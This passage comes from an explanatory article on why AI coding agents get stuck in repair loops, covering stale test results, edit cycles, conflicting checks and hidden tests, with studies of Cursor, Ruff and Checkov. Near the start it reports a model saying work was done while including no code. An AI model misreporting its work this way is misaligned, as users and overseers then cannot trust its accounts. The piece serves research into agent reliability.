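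The result for the 7B model is weaker. It failed 12 times with outdated reports and 5 times with current ones, a difference that was not significant. In all five failures with current reports, the model said the work was done but included no code, and the harness counted the response as a broken patch. The 12 failures with outdated reports came from very few tasks, but they include the clearest example of the mechanism. One task asks for a function that encrypts text by shifting each letter four places along the alphabet, and the faulty program shifted letters by 12. Given the correct program and the old report, the 7B model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The 14B model did not make this mistake, but it broke programs in 12 of the 27 tasks.

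These experiments measured only one revision each, so they show that an old report can lead a model to undo a fix, but not how long a loop would keep undoing fixes. When Gao and colleagues had the 7B model revise its programs three times, using reports that were always one revision old, 66.0% of the programs ended up correct, compared with 69.3% with current reports. Both models are small and date from 2024, and stronger models may more often detect that a report doesn't match the code they are given.

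### How delay arises in practice

In the simplest repair loop, the agent edits, waits for the tests and then edits again, so the test results describe the current code even if the tests are slow. The results become outdated when something changes the code during the wait. Google's FlowAgent repairs failing tests on changes that developers are still working on. Ziftci and colleagues report that it needed a median of 9.85 minutes from the failure notice to a working fix, but a quarter of developers had edited their change within 6.72 minutes. FlowAgent discarded 126,310 of 421,818 successful fixes, or about 30%, because the developer had modified or submitted the change in the meantime.

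FlowAgent acts here as an asynchronous reviewer, commenting on code while someone else continues to edit it. Ziftci and colleagues interviewed nine developers, two of whom said that suggestions had arrived after they had begun their own repair. One of the two confirmed that the late suggestion was correct. A person can ignore a late suggestion, but a coding agent that automatically applied every review comment might overwrite a newer fix.

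Old results can also come from a cache, a stored copy that a program reads instead of the original. In *Linter issues showing in the problem pane, but don't actually exist*, a user of a December 2024 version of Cursor described an agent trying to fix linter errors that it had already fixed. The errors disappeared when the user restarted the editor. Editors usually get such errors from a language server, a background program that analyses the code and publishes its findings when ready. By then, the agent may have already read the old list. *fix(lsp): mitigate stale diagnostics*, by Rocha and Nering, changed how the coding agent Crush waits for these findings after an edit. A fixed wait is not enough if the server is slow, so some harnesses pass on only findings that the server has tied to the edited version.

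File contents can be out of date too. In *Serious problem with agent's work*, a user of a late-2025 version of Cursor reported that the editor displayed the agent's changes without saving them, so the agent did not see them when it made its next edit. The user had to save each file by hand after every edit.

Parallel agents make such mismatches more likely. Lyu and Zhang (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that an agent may spend minutes generating text between reading a file and writing to it, while another agent's edits take effect immediately. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could start helper agents. They found 804 coordination failures, of which 213 (26.5%) involved agents writing to the same or related files without coordinating. In one run, a helper replaced a program's main file with a different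 design after the main agent had written and built the program. The successful build no longer matched the code in the folder, and the main agent had to reconcile the two designs. The clearest cases of stale evidence, where an agent changed the program after the main agent had verified it, made up only seven of the failures.

### Delay and mislabelled evidence

An agent can handle delay if it knows which version a result describes. In the word-count example, an agent that knows the count is one draft old, and remembers removing 40 words since then, can calculate that no error remains. It then stops swinging back and forth, without any change to the gain or the speed of the feedback. An agent that takes the old count for a current one tries to correct the same error again. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the prompt presented outdated reports as current. None of the tests labelled an old report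 as old, so it remains unclear how much damage a correct label would have prevented.

Evidence can also be wrong about the current code even when feedback is immediate. Many projects have an instruction file that tells agents how to build and test the code, and it can become outdated as the project changes. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports that agents followed an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in 55 of 80. They never followed an outdated file location, because they found the right file within two tool calls. With corrected instructions, no agent took the old path. With the line about the procedure removed, agents still used the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, having guessed it from the structure of the code, so the outdated instruction doesn't explain all 55 runs.

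Telling the agent which source takes precedence can help in such cases. According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), a harness presents the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, and training teaches models to prioritize instructions. Claude Code and Codex mostly followed the outdated file until the researchers added one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation. Both agents then followed the code in about nine out of ten choices across 40 projects.

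When results are delayed, the error in the equation eventually changes direction because the agent gets feedback about its own overshoot. This never happens if the results are permanently outdated. For example, if the word count stays at "40 too long" however often the agent edits, an agent with a gain of 1 removes 40 words every time, and the error runs 40, 0, −40, −80 and so on.

Two reports about Cursor resemble these patterns. In *Agent stuck in editing loop* (2026), a user described an agent that made an edit, treated it as failed and repeated it, leaving duplicates in the file. Cursor's staff replied that several models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Cursor's Composer 1.5, sometimes failed to detect that their edits had already been applied. That fits the drift, since each new copy takes the file further from the intended version.

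The second report, *Composer 2 keeps reverting and reapplying code changes repeatedly*, concerns a newer Cursor model and a version of the editor from April 2026. The staff confirmed the problem in their logs and gave the same diagnosis, that the model "doesn't realize its edits were already applied". This explains why Composer 2 would reapply a change, but not why it would revert one first. The staff also did not say whether the harness had given the model old file contents or the model had failed to use current ones. Old contents would be stale evidence, which fresher contents could fix. Failure to use current contents would be the "feedback blindness" Wang and colleagues described, which could persist even with perfect information. The staff suggested stopping the agent and switching to another model, or starting a new chat, as workarounds. These might help with either fault, so they don't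 identify the cause.

### Tying each result to the code it describes

A harness can prevent many of these errors by recording which version produced each result. Gao and colleagues propose storing every test result with a hash of the code, a hash of the test suite and an identifier for the test run. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and in practice it changes whenever they do. Before the agent revises the code based on a result, the harness compares the stored code hash with the hash of the current code. If they differ, the harness must rerun the tests, leave the code unchanged or ask for help instead of letting the agent edit based on the old result.

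In the `clean` example, the failure report would carry the hash of the version with `line.strip()`. The current version uses `line.rstrip()`, so the hashes would not match and the harness would rerun both tests. Both would pass, and the agent would have nothing to repair.

Gao and colleagues applied the rule to their recorded runs, and it blocked all 46 cases in which outdated reports had led to broken code. This result was guaranteed, because all of those reports came from a different program. They also tested the rule in an agent working on 24 real bugs from Python projects. It raised the share of runs that ended with an accepted and correct fix by only 0.7 percentage points, which was not significant. So few runs ended with any accepted fix that the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit.

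Requiring results to match the whole program can be stricter than necessary, because correcting a single comment invalidates every earlier result, even for code that nobody touched. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe a narrower rule in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026). Their system for parallel agents, STORM, gives each file a version number and records which versions an agent has read. It rejects an edit if any of those files has changed since the agent read it, and returns the current contents with a list of the changes, because the agent might otherwise submit the same outdated edit again. STORM also briefly reserves the file for the agent whose edit it rejected, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

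Liu and colleagues compared STORM with the common approach of giving each agent its own copy of the code and merging the copies at the end. On Commit0-Lite, where agents write the missing code of 16 libraries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests with STORM, 63.8% with separate copies and 66.4% as a single agent. With the other two models, STORM again beat separate copies but did slightly worse than a single agent on this measure. STORM's agents also share one folder and leave notes for each other in the code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about old versions.

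Discarding every outdated result can also stall a repair loop. For asynchronous training, *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (2022) proves that ignoring the most delayed corrections slows learning by at most half, because fewer than half of all corrections arrive that late. A repair loop has no such guarantee. If agents always change the code before the tests finish, the harness will discard every result as outdated. At some point, the agents must stop editing long enough to test one version.

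A result can also be wrong when the hash matches. A flaky test can fail on the version that the hash identifies, and the environment can change while the code stays the same. Li and colleagues describe two helper agents that stored test data in the same temporary folder. One replaced the second's data, and the second kept working with the wrong files. A hash of the program would have matched throughout. To catch or prevent this, the harness would also have to record the test data and environment, or give each agent separate ones.

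## Cycles: returning to code already tried

An agent can loop even if its edits are the right size and its test results are current. If it always responds to the same code in the same way, it will repeat the same edits once one of them returns the code to an earlier version. To explain this kind of loop, we need to know what edit the agent makes to each version of the code, not how strongly or how late it reacts.

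### Why a deterministic loop must repeat

Let f stand for one revision, so that the loop turns a state x into f(x), then into f(f(x)), and so on. The loop is deterministic if a given state always leads to the same next state. Suppose there are N possible states. After N revisions the loop has passed through N + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one of them must have come up twice. From the second visit onwards the loop follows the same path as it did after the first, and it will go on doing so until something outside it intervenes. In this example, each letter is a state:

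```
A → B → C → D → E → C → D → E → C → ...
```

A and B, which the loop visits only once, form the transient. C, D and E form a cycle of length three. If C had led straight back to itself, it would have been a fixed point. A deterministic loop with finitely many states must eventually reach a cycle or a fixed point, unless the harness stops it first.

This argument gives no useful limit on how long the loop can run before it repeats, though. If each character can take about 100 values, there are about 10^2000 possible files of 1,000 characters. If f mapped each file to another at random, the loop would typically need around 10^1000 revisions, the square root of that number, to repeat itself. Real models often return to earlier code within a few dozen revisions, so their edits must lead many different files towards the same few.

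The argument also assumes that a state can recur, which is impossible while the harness keeps adding revisions to the history in the prompt. The same code can still recur, but the model may respond to it differently.

Most agents are not deterministic either, because the model usually picks each piece of text at random from the likely candidates. Each state can then lead to several others, each with some probability, which makes the loop a Markov chain. The agent can therefore return to old code without repeating everything that followed. If it has a 5% chance of leaving a cycle on each pass, it will leave after 20 passes on average, although about a third of runs will still be in the cycle at that point. Only a group of states with no exit traps the loop permanently, but a user whose budget runs out before the agent leaves a cycle can't tell whether the cycle had an exit.

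### Limit cycles and the alternation at a gain of 2

In control theory, a limit cycle is a repeating path that is isolated, meaning that no other repeating path lies close to it. If the cycle is stable, every path that starts near it converges to it. A thermostat that turns the furnace on at 19 degrees and off at 21 produces a stable limit cycle, because the temperature ends up swinging across the same range however warm the house is at the start.

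The endless alternation at a gain of 2 doesn't qualify, because the size of its swing depends on the starting error. Each starting error produces its own cycle, with others right beside it, and no cycle attracts the others. Adding three words to the text halfway through permanently changes the size of the swing.

A stable limit cycle requires a gain that depends on the size of the error. Suppose an agent overshoots proportionally more on small errors than on large ones, so that each revision reverses the sign of the error and changes its size from |e| to √(10·|e|). The gain is then 1 + √(10/|e|). It is below 2 for errors larger than 10 words, so those swings shrink, and above 2 for smaller errors, so those grow. This table compares the two agents, with errors in words.

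| Agent | Start | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Revision 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain always 2 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| Gain always 2 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Gain depends on error | 40 | −20 | 14.1 | −11.9 | 10.9 | −10.4 |
| Gain depends on error | 2.5 | −5 | 7.1 | −8.4 | 9.2 | −9.6 |

The second agent ends up alternating between 10 words too long and 10 words too short from either starting point. The gain no longer has to be exactly 2 from the outset to produce a steady alternation, because the loop settles into one over time.

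There is no natural measure of distance between programs, and any two different files differ by at least one character, so every cycle of files is trivially isolated. The useful test is whether the cycle is stable, meaning that the loop returns to it after someone slightly changes the code partway through.

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on ordinary text. They had a model paraphrase a passage and keep paraphrasing the result, for 15 rounds in total. The texts soon fell into a two-step cycle, with each version closely resembling the one two rounds earlier. For GPT-4o-mini, the average similarity between such versions was 0.83, where 1 means identical. The pattern persisted when they made sampling more random, chose a prompt at random each round, or alternated between four different models. When they altered 5%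 of the text after every round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the similarity only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

This behaviour is much closer to a stable limit cycle than to the alternation at a gain of 2, where each disturbance would have had a permanent effect. But the versions were similar rather than identical, and paraphrasing is unusually prone to cycles of length two because the original text is always a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. A bug fix shouldn't be reversible in this way, because undoing it brings back the bug.

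### Bug-fixing without tests

Wang-Lin and colleagues studied cycles in code directly. They took 20 programming competition problems and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each, some correct and some not. The typical program was about 40 lines long. A model received one program at a time and was told that it might or might not contain bugs. The model's revised version then became the input for the next revision. The model saw no test results, history or description of what the program was for. The researchers used hidden tests, 23 per problem on average, only to judge correctness afterwards. Runs lasted up to 100 revisions.

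They tested two small models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, with two ways of editing. In one, the model rewrote the whole file. In the other, it named the most important bug and supplied one search-and-replace edit. The table shows the repair and damage rates, in percent, when the models always chose their most probable output.

| Starting code | Way of editing | Gemini repair | Gemini damage | Qwen repair | Qwen damage |
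|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Search and replace | 6.2 | 29.3 | 4.1 | 42.4 |
| Correct | Whole file | 4.0 | 16.5 | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| Incorrect | Search and replace | 2.3 | 26.1 | 0.4 | 44.0 |
| Incorrect | Whole file | 10.1 | 7.3 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

A revision was more likely to break a correct program than to repair an incorrect one in every case except Gemini rewriting whole files that had started out incorrect, where the difference is within the margin of error. With random sampling, most of the rates were far lower. For example, Gemini's damage rate on whole files that started out correct dropped from 16.5% to 1.5%. Much of that drop is probably due to when the runs ended. Wang-Lin and colleagues stopped the deterministic runs at the first repeated program, but the sampled runs could continue to 100 revisions, and any revisions after the code had stopped changing would have lowered the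 rates.

In the deterministic runs, any return to earlier code meant that the loop had reached a fixed point or a cycle. With search-and-replace edits, a fixed point could arise in four ways:

- The model reported that the program had no bugs.
- The model reported a bug, but its replacement was identical to the original text. In one case, it complained that a `break` statement was in the wrong place and then put back the same lines.
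- The text to be replaced did not occur in the program, so the harness changed nothing.
- The model's output degenerated into repeated sentences.

Only the first of these is a decision to stop. In the others, the model is still trying to fix a bug, and it would repeat the same useless edit forever because it gets no feedback that the last one had no effect. A harness that returned an error message for a failed search would change the state and give the model a chance to try something else.

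The cycles show the same lack of memory. In one, Gemini alternated between `l - k` and `l - k + 1` when calculating the length of part of an email or web address. The right answer depends on whether `l` marks the last character or the position after it. Oddly, at each revision, its explanation supported one expression, but its edit replaced that expression with the other.

Some cycles contained only incorrect programs, some only correct ones, and some both. The mixed cycles are hard to explain with the gain equation, in which zero error leads to zero correction, so a correct program stays unchanged. Here the model changed correct programs because it misidentified them as buggy. Tests don't always prevent this. When Gao and colleagues forced a model to keep revising with current test reports, the share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after one revision to 67.3% after two, although the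 share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7%.

### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

Search-and-replace edits led to many more cycles than whole-file rewrites. The cycles were also longer and took more revisions to reach. The model explained its reasoning before a search-and-replace edit but not before a rewrite, so Wang-Lin and colleagues repeated the whole-file runs with the same kind of explanation first. The difference remained, which means the explanation did not cause it.

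They suggest that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, while a small edit may need a second one to compensate for it. They also suspect that a model often tends toward one version of a program. A rewrite can produce that version directly, but a series of small edits has to pass through mixtures of it and the old one. However, the prompt for small edits also limited the model to one bug per revision, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of that limit.

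Wang-Lin and colleagues also searched Qwen's internal activity for what drives the editing. They asked the model whether each program contained a bug, and kept two groups of programs: those where it was at least 90% confident of a yes, and those where it was at least 90% confident of a no. They then averaged the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, over each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, which they could add to or subtract from the model's activity while it worked.

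Subtracting the direction stopped the editing altogether, so the model damaged no correct programs and repaired no incorrect ones. It also accepted a program that printed "Hello, Word!", a typo it recognised without the intervention. Adding the direction made the model find fault with a correct "Hello, World!" program. In the repair loop, adding it produced only slightly more rounds of editing, because the model began trying to replace text that was not in the program and the runs ended early. The researchers had sorted the programs by whether the model judged them buggy, not by whether they contained bugs. The direction therefore controls how readily the model judges a program to be buggy. Subtracting it has the same drawback as lowering the gain in a noisy loop, because the agent also ignores real errors.

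These results come from two small models working blind on short programs. The researchers call for experiments with larger models and clear goals. A stronger model given a failing test and a description of the task should be able to tell whether `l - k` or `l - k + 1` is right.

Stronger agents with feedback still bring back deleted code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of systems that generate many versions of a program, score each one and build on the better ones. The five models included Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the median run, about 30% of added lines had already appeared and been deleted in the same lineage, typically five iterations earlier. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs.

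The main text describes these lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to the appendix, the rate also includes lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing. A returning line is also much weaker evidence of a cycle than a returning program, because the line may work in its new surroundings. On a single programming task, lines in which only the numbers changed made up 20% of the code changes when DeepSeek's reasoning model submitted edits and 2% when it rewrote the whole program, which fits Wang-Lin and colleagues' finding about small edits.

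### Repetition with exact feedback

In Wang-Lin and colleagues' loop, the model had no way to know that its edits were failing. In Jiang and colleagues' writing tasks, the model had exact feedback and the full history, yet most failed runs still included at least one exact copy of an earlier draft. This happened in 84.8% of failed exact-length runs, 78.7% of failed lexical runs and 90.2% of failed compositional runs.

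Jiang and colleagues sorted the failures by how they ended. A run ended in a fixed point if its last three drafts were identical, and in a cycle if it ended with the same block of two, three or four drafts twice in a row.

| How the failed run ended | Exact length (5,272 runs) | Lexical (4,805 runs) | Compositional (2,093 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 55.4% | 48.9% | 71.2% |
| Cycle | 13.6% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
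| Some other repetition | 15.8% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| No repetition | 15.2% | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Among exact-length runs that settled into a pattern, fixed points, where the agent keeps submitting the same text, outnumbered cycles by about four to one. The ratio could differ for code, where two conflicting checks can make the agent alternate between versions. Nine drafts are too few to reveal a cycle longer than four drafts, so the table somewhat understates cycles.

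Only the text reaches a fixed point in these cases, since the growing history keeps changing the state. Such a run can still recover, but it seldom does. Jiang and colleagues examined the 6,274 exact-length runs that had not succeeded by the fourth revision, comparing runs with and without repeats and adjusting for the remaining error, the progress so far and the model. The odds of succeeding by the eighth revision were about 95% lower for a run in which every draft had been a repeat than for one with no repeats (odds ratio 0.047, 95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.130). If a run without repeats had a 50% chance of success, a comparable run made up entirely of repeats would have about a 4% chance.

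This makes repetition a useful warning sign, and automatic loop detectors rely on it. But repeating a draft doesn't necessarily cause the failure. A model may repeat itself because it can't work out how to remove three words, and forcing it to write something different would then not help much.

### Two effects of memory

An agent may repeat a failed attempt if the prompt leaves out the history, because it has no record of what it has already tried. Including the history can also lead to repetition, because the agent may copy the failed attempts in it.

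*Towards Automated Ontology Generation from Unstructured Text* (Talukder, Mridul and Seneviratne, 2026) describes a system that turned life insurance contracts into ontologies, which are formal descriptions of concepts and how they relate. When a syntax or logic checker found an error, a bug-fixing agent tried to correct the file. After each failed attempt, the harness deleted the record of the agent's actions to save space, and the model wrote a short summary of what it had tried.

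The summaries did little to break the loops. The agent was instructed to read 200 lines on either side of the line reported in the error message, but it kept reading the same few lines around it. The real cause, such as a missing full stop, could be dozens of lines earlier. When the agent found nothing, it sometimes guessed, adding commas, semicolons or repeated statements until the file was full of useless code. The harness allowed up to 1,000 attempts, and the researchers had to stop some runs by hand.

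Talukder and colleagues never ran the same system with the history intact, so their results don't show that the missing history caused the loop. The misleading line number might have been enough by itself. They also used a medium-sized model, ran each configuration once and identified these patterns by reading the logs.

The evidence for copying is better because Jiang and colleagues tested it experimentally. They took exact-length runs in which a model had just repeated a draft, at the third revision or later, and continued each run twice, once with the whole history and once with only the task, the current draft and the current feedback, keeping everything else the same. They counted an escape if the next draft was unlike any earlier one.

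| Model | Runs | Increase in escapes after reset | Success with full history | Success after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 42.2 points | 10.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-4 9B | 120 | 49.2 points | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Removing the history made both models far more likely to write something new, and more likely to change the length in the right direction, so the old drafts seem to have been part of what kept the models repeating themselves. But final success rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 percentage points, and the rise for Llama was not significant in one of the two statistical tests. Most runs stopped repeating but still didn't reach a solution. The researchers had used trial runs to choose the cases (Llama's drafts that were too long and GLM's that were too short), so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

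A smaller test varied how much history remained, using 60 of GLM's repeated drafts from the other task families. GLM escaped in 10.0% of cases with the full history, 25.0% with the last two drafts and their feedback, 51.7% with only the last draft and its feedback, and 66.7% with no history. The success rate never rose above 5.0%.

Resets didn't always help even with escape. In 868 cases covering three other models and three other kinds of task, the change in escapes ranged from a fall of 60.6 points to a rise of 36.0. This is partly because a reset can recreate the prompt that the model has just answered. If a model repeats its first draft at the first revision, the history contains only that draft and its feedback, so deleting the history leaves the prompt unchanged. A model that always chooses its most probable output should then give the same answer again, and it did so in 199 of 209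 such cases. Without these cases, the effect of a reset on escapes in Qwen3 14B's sentence-length tasks changed from a fall of 31.7 points to a rise of 13.0. For two other combinations of model and task, resets still reduced escapes.

The same reasoning applies to a complete restart, which discards the current code along with the history. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, recommend restarts because most of the models they tested on short programming exercises lost 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. But in a deterministic loop, restarting with the same prompt would replay the same run. A restart can help only if the model samples at random or something in the prompt has changed.

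Experiments with code repair have given mixed results on how much history to keep. *S* (2025), a paper on code generation, compared giving models all their earlier attempts with giving them only the latest. Giving only the latest improved results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B but worsened them for the other two models.

A little memory may only lengthen the cycle. In the paraphrasing experiments, Wang and colleagues also showed the model the version before the current one, so that it could avoid both. The model then cycled through three versions instead of two, returning each time to the most recent one it could no longer see. A coding agent that remembers only its last failed fix could likewise cycle through three fixes. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing agents a list of the code they have deleted, which would cover more of the past without reproducing every failed attempt in full. They have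 not tested the idea, and Talukder and colleagues' summaries show that a record of past attempts can fail if the model draws the wrong lesson from it.

Taking a stubborn bug to a fresh chat, as recommended in the Cursor forum, clears the history and can therefore stop an agent from copying its earlier attempts, but the new attempt won't necessarily be better.

### What counts as a cycle

Suppose an agent keeps switching the function `clean` between two versions that both pass every test:

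```
1  edit: return line.rstrip()                both tests passed
2  edit: return re.sub(r"\s+$", "", line)    both tests passed
3  edit: return line.rstrip()                both tests passed
```

This is a cycle, although the repair and damage rates are both zero and the user would get working code whenever the loop stopped. Wang-Lin and colleagues observed cycles like this, in which every program was correct. A harness that stopped as soon as the tests passed would never enter one. The cycle occurs only when something other than a failing test prompts more edits, such as a reviewer whose preferences change or, in their experiment, the model's own assessment that something is wrong. It wastes time and money, and one of the unnecessary edits may break something.

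Other long runs never return to the same code. About 15% of Jiang and colleagues' failed exact-length runs contained no repeated draft, and two of the less successful models, Granite 3.3 8B and Falcon-H1 7B, failed in this way especially often. An agent that keeps producing new drafts therefore may not be making progress. It can even oscillate without repeating a draft if the swings keep growing, as they do at a gain of 2.5. The ontology agent that kept adding punctuation also never returned to an earlier file, because the file only grew.

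A harness could compare versions less strictly, ignoring comments and spacing, to catch an agent that restores an old fix under a new comment. It could also track where the edits fall. *Your Wish Is My Commit* measures the share of each turn's edits that fall on parts of the program the agent has already changed, on the grounds that an agent that keeps returning to the same code is not converging. This measure would catch some of the long runs that exact comparison misses, but it would also flag an agent that is gradually improving one difficult function.

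Comparing only test results can mistake new code for code already tried. Two tests have four possible combinations of results, so any run with five versions must repeat a combination, even if the fifth version comes right before the solution. In the earlier log of an agent moving between four faulty versions of `clean`, the fourth version failed the same test as the first.

The strict definition misses many stuck agents, but it is conclusive for a deterministic loop. If the whole state repeats, the same revisions will follow, so the harness can stop without losing any chance of success. With looser comparisons, a match means only that the agent has probably stopped making progress.

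## Conflicting checks: when one fix breaks another

In the Cursor user's loop and in the `clean` example, each fix broke something else. This can happen in three situations, which call for different remedies:

- The checks contradict each other, so no code can pass them all. If a new test required `clean` to keep trailing spaces, it could never pass together with `test_padding`.
- The checks are compatible, but the agent's fix for each one breaks the other, as when it switched between `line` and `line.strip()` without trying `line.rstrip()`.
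- The agent can't see the check that it breaks. If the harness ran only `test_padding`, the agent could write `line.strip()`, see a pass and stop, without learning that `test_indent` now fails.

### Contradictory checks

The Python linter Ruff provides an example that involves no language model. Ruff can correct many of the faults it finds, and it rechecks the file after each round of corrections until it has nothing left to correct. Two of its rules concern imports, the lines that make code from elsewhere available in a file. Rule I002 inserts any import that the project's settings list as required. Rule PYI025 requires imports of the type `Set` from Python's `collections.abc` module to rename it `AbstractSet`, because programmers easily confuse it with the built-in `set`, according to *unaliased-collections-abc-set-import (PYI025)*, the rule's documentation from Ruff's developer, Astral.

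Suppose a project's settings require the import under its original name. The two rules then work against each other:

```
I002     insert   from collections.abc import Set
PYI025   change   from collections.abc import Set as AbstractSet
I002     insert   from collections.abc import Set
PYI025   change   from collections.abc import Set as AbstractSet
```

Ruff stopped after 100 iterations and reported that it had failed to converge. The pull request *Avoid infinite loop between `I002` and `PYI025`* (#23352, February 2026) fixed this by making Ruff compare the settings at startup. If they conflict, Ruff no longer runs and instead suggests either requiring the import under the name `AbstractSet` or turning off `PYI025`. An earlier proposal would have made `I002` less strict about names, but a reviewer preferred to reject the settings because it makes no sense to both require and forbid an import.

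The settings caused this loop, not gain or delay. Ruff identified each violation correctly from current information, and each correction did what its rule required. Having a capable AI agent make the corrections instead would not have helped, because someone still had to decide which rule mattered more.

Ruff can detect this conflict at startup because its developers wrote code to compare these two rules. Tests are harder to compare. Two tests clearly contradict each other if they require different results from the same call, such as `f(2) == 4` and `f(2) == 5`. But there may also be no known way to write a program that passes both a speed test and an accuracy test, and reading the two tests would not reveal this.

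### Compatible checks with competing fixes

An agent can also alternate forever between two checks even when some code would pass both. Suppose a program contains two numbers, x and y. Check A requires x = y, and the agent fixes a failure by setting x to y. Check B requires x + y = 2, and the agent fixes a failure by setting y to 2 − x. The values (1, 1) pass both checks. The table compares an agent that makes each correction in full with one that moves only halfway, both starting from (0, 0).

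| Revision | Check fixed | Full correction (x, y) | Half correction (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | B | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | A | (2, 2) | (0.5, 1) |
| 3 | B | (2, 0) | (0.5, 1.25) |
| 4 | A | (0, 0) | (0.88, 1.25) |
| 5 | B | (0, 2) | (0.88, 1.19) |
| 6 | A | (2, 2) | (1.03, 1.19) |
| 7 | B | (2, 0) | (1.03, 1.08) |
| 8 | A | (0, 0) | (1.05, 1.08) |

With full corrections, the agent returns to its starting point every four revisions. This oscillation comes entirely from combining the two checks. Each correction fully removes the error measured by its own check, with a gain of 1 and no delay, so either check alone would pass after a single revision.

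To see why half corrections work, let u = x − 1 and v = y − 1 be the distances from the solution. With a gain of g, fixing B turns v into (1 − g)·v − g·u, and fixing A then turns u into (1 − g)·u + g·v. At a gain of 1, each pair of fixes reverses the sign of u, so the agent jumps from one side of the solution to the other and never gets closer. At a gain of 0.5, each pair of fixes halves the distance on average. The agent never lands exactly on (1, 1), but it soon gets close enough to pass any check with a small tolerance. This loop settles only if the gain is between 0 and 1, whereas a loop with a single check settles at any gain between 0 and 2.

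An agent can cycle like this even when the checks are compatible, as they are here, and contradictory checks don't always cause a cycle. If check B instead required y = x + 2, no values could pass both checks, and full corrections would take the agent through (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 4) and so on without repeating. Half corrections would slow this drift but not end it.

Corrections to code can seldom be halved. `line.rstrip()` does half of what `line.strip()` does, but half of a typical bug fix leaves the program broken. It is more practical to consider both requirements together, just as x = y and x + y = 2 can be solved in one step when seen side by side. In the cycle, however, exactly one check fails after every revision, so a harness that reports only failures never shows the agent both requirements at once. To find the solution, the agent has to read the passing tests too,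 or remember what it was fixing one revision earlier.

### Alternating security checks in infrastructure code

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) looked for this kind of alternation in infrastructure code, which lists the servers, storage and permissions a cloud provider should set up. They gave 458 tasks to two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. For each task, the model wrote a first version, then revised it up to five times using error messages from a syntax check and from Checkov, a program that looks for insecure settings. They tracked 30 security checks across 5,968 runs, which included different prompts and degrees of randomness.

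Agyekum and Santos define a check as oscillating if it passes, fails and passes again during a run, or fails, passes and fails again. They found this in 28.5% of runs. The three checks that oscillated most often, in 925, 922 and 832 runs, all concern access control, meaning who may do what in the cloud account. These checks test, for example, whether a policy grants permissions too broadly. Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models cycled between configurations that each satisfied some of the access-control checks, much like the agent switching between values of x and y, but they did not test this explanation.

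The 28.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' other results. Both forms of oscillation include a change from pass to fail, which is a regression, so every run with an oscillating check should also contain a regression. Yet the researchers report regressions in only 823 runs (13.8%), fewer than the 925 in which a single check supposedly oscillated, and they don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that they counted regressions only between consecutive revisions, while an oscillation might span a revision with no Checkov results. They also acknowledge that some of their records may combine revisions from separate attempts at the same task, which could create oscillations that never occurred in any single loop.

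The regression rate depends heavily on how regressions are counted. A single Checkov check can apply to several parts of a configuration, so it may pass for one storage bucket and fail for another. The main count of 2,639 regressions includes any check that passed for at least one part before a revision and failed for at least one part after it. A stricter count, which includes only checks that changed from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, gives 282 regressions in 3.3% of runs. Access control makes up 38.5% of the regressions in the main count but only 9.2% in the strict one. Much of the apparent instability in access control may therefore come from configurations that contain several policies, some sound and some not. But the strict count misses real regressions, such as a revision that breaks nine buckets out of ten.

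The models later fixed 967 of the 2,639 regressions (36.6%), usually at the next revision. A regression is therefore weak evidence that a loop is stuck, because the same feedback often leads the model to fix it. But most regressions lasted until the run ended, and a check that recovers can fail again.

Revisions that caused a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. An automatic classifier attributed 79.0% of these revisions to restructuring, in which the model adds, removes or replaces whole blocks of the configuration and loses security settings in the process. Nobody compared the classifier's labels with human judgement, and difficult tasks may independently cause both larger edits and more regressions. Agyekum and Santos propose telling the model explicitly when a check that used to pass has started to fail. This would show the model both competing requirements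 at once, but they have not tested it.

### Checks the agent cannot see

An agent can respond well to all the feedback it gets and still break something that none of its checks cover. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, using 280 series of 20 programming requests each, derived from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request builds on the code the agent left after the previous one, but the agent starts each in a fresh conversation with no memory of earlier ones. After each request, a separate program runs tests for all the requests so far, but the agent sees neither the tests nor their results.

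Ten models finished an average of 51% of the series with every hidden test passing. The share of attempts in which the agent broke a passing test at some point ranged from 22.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

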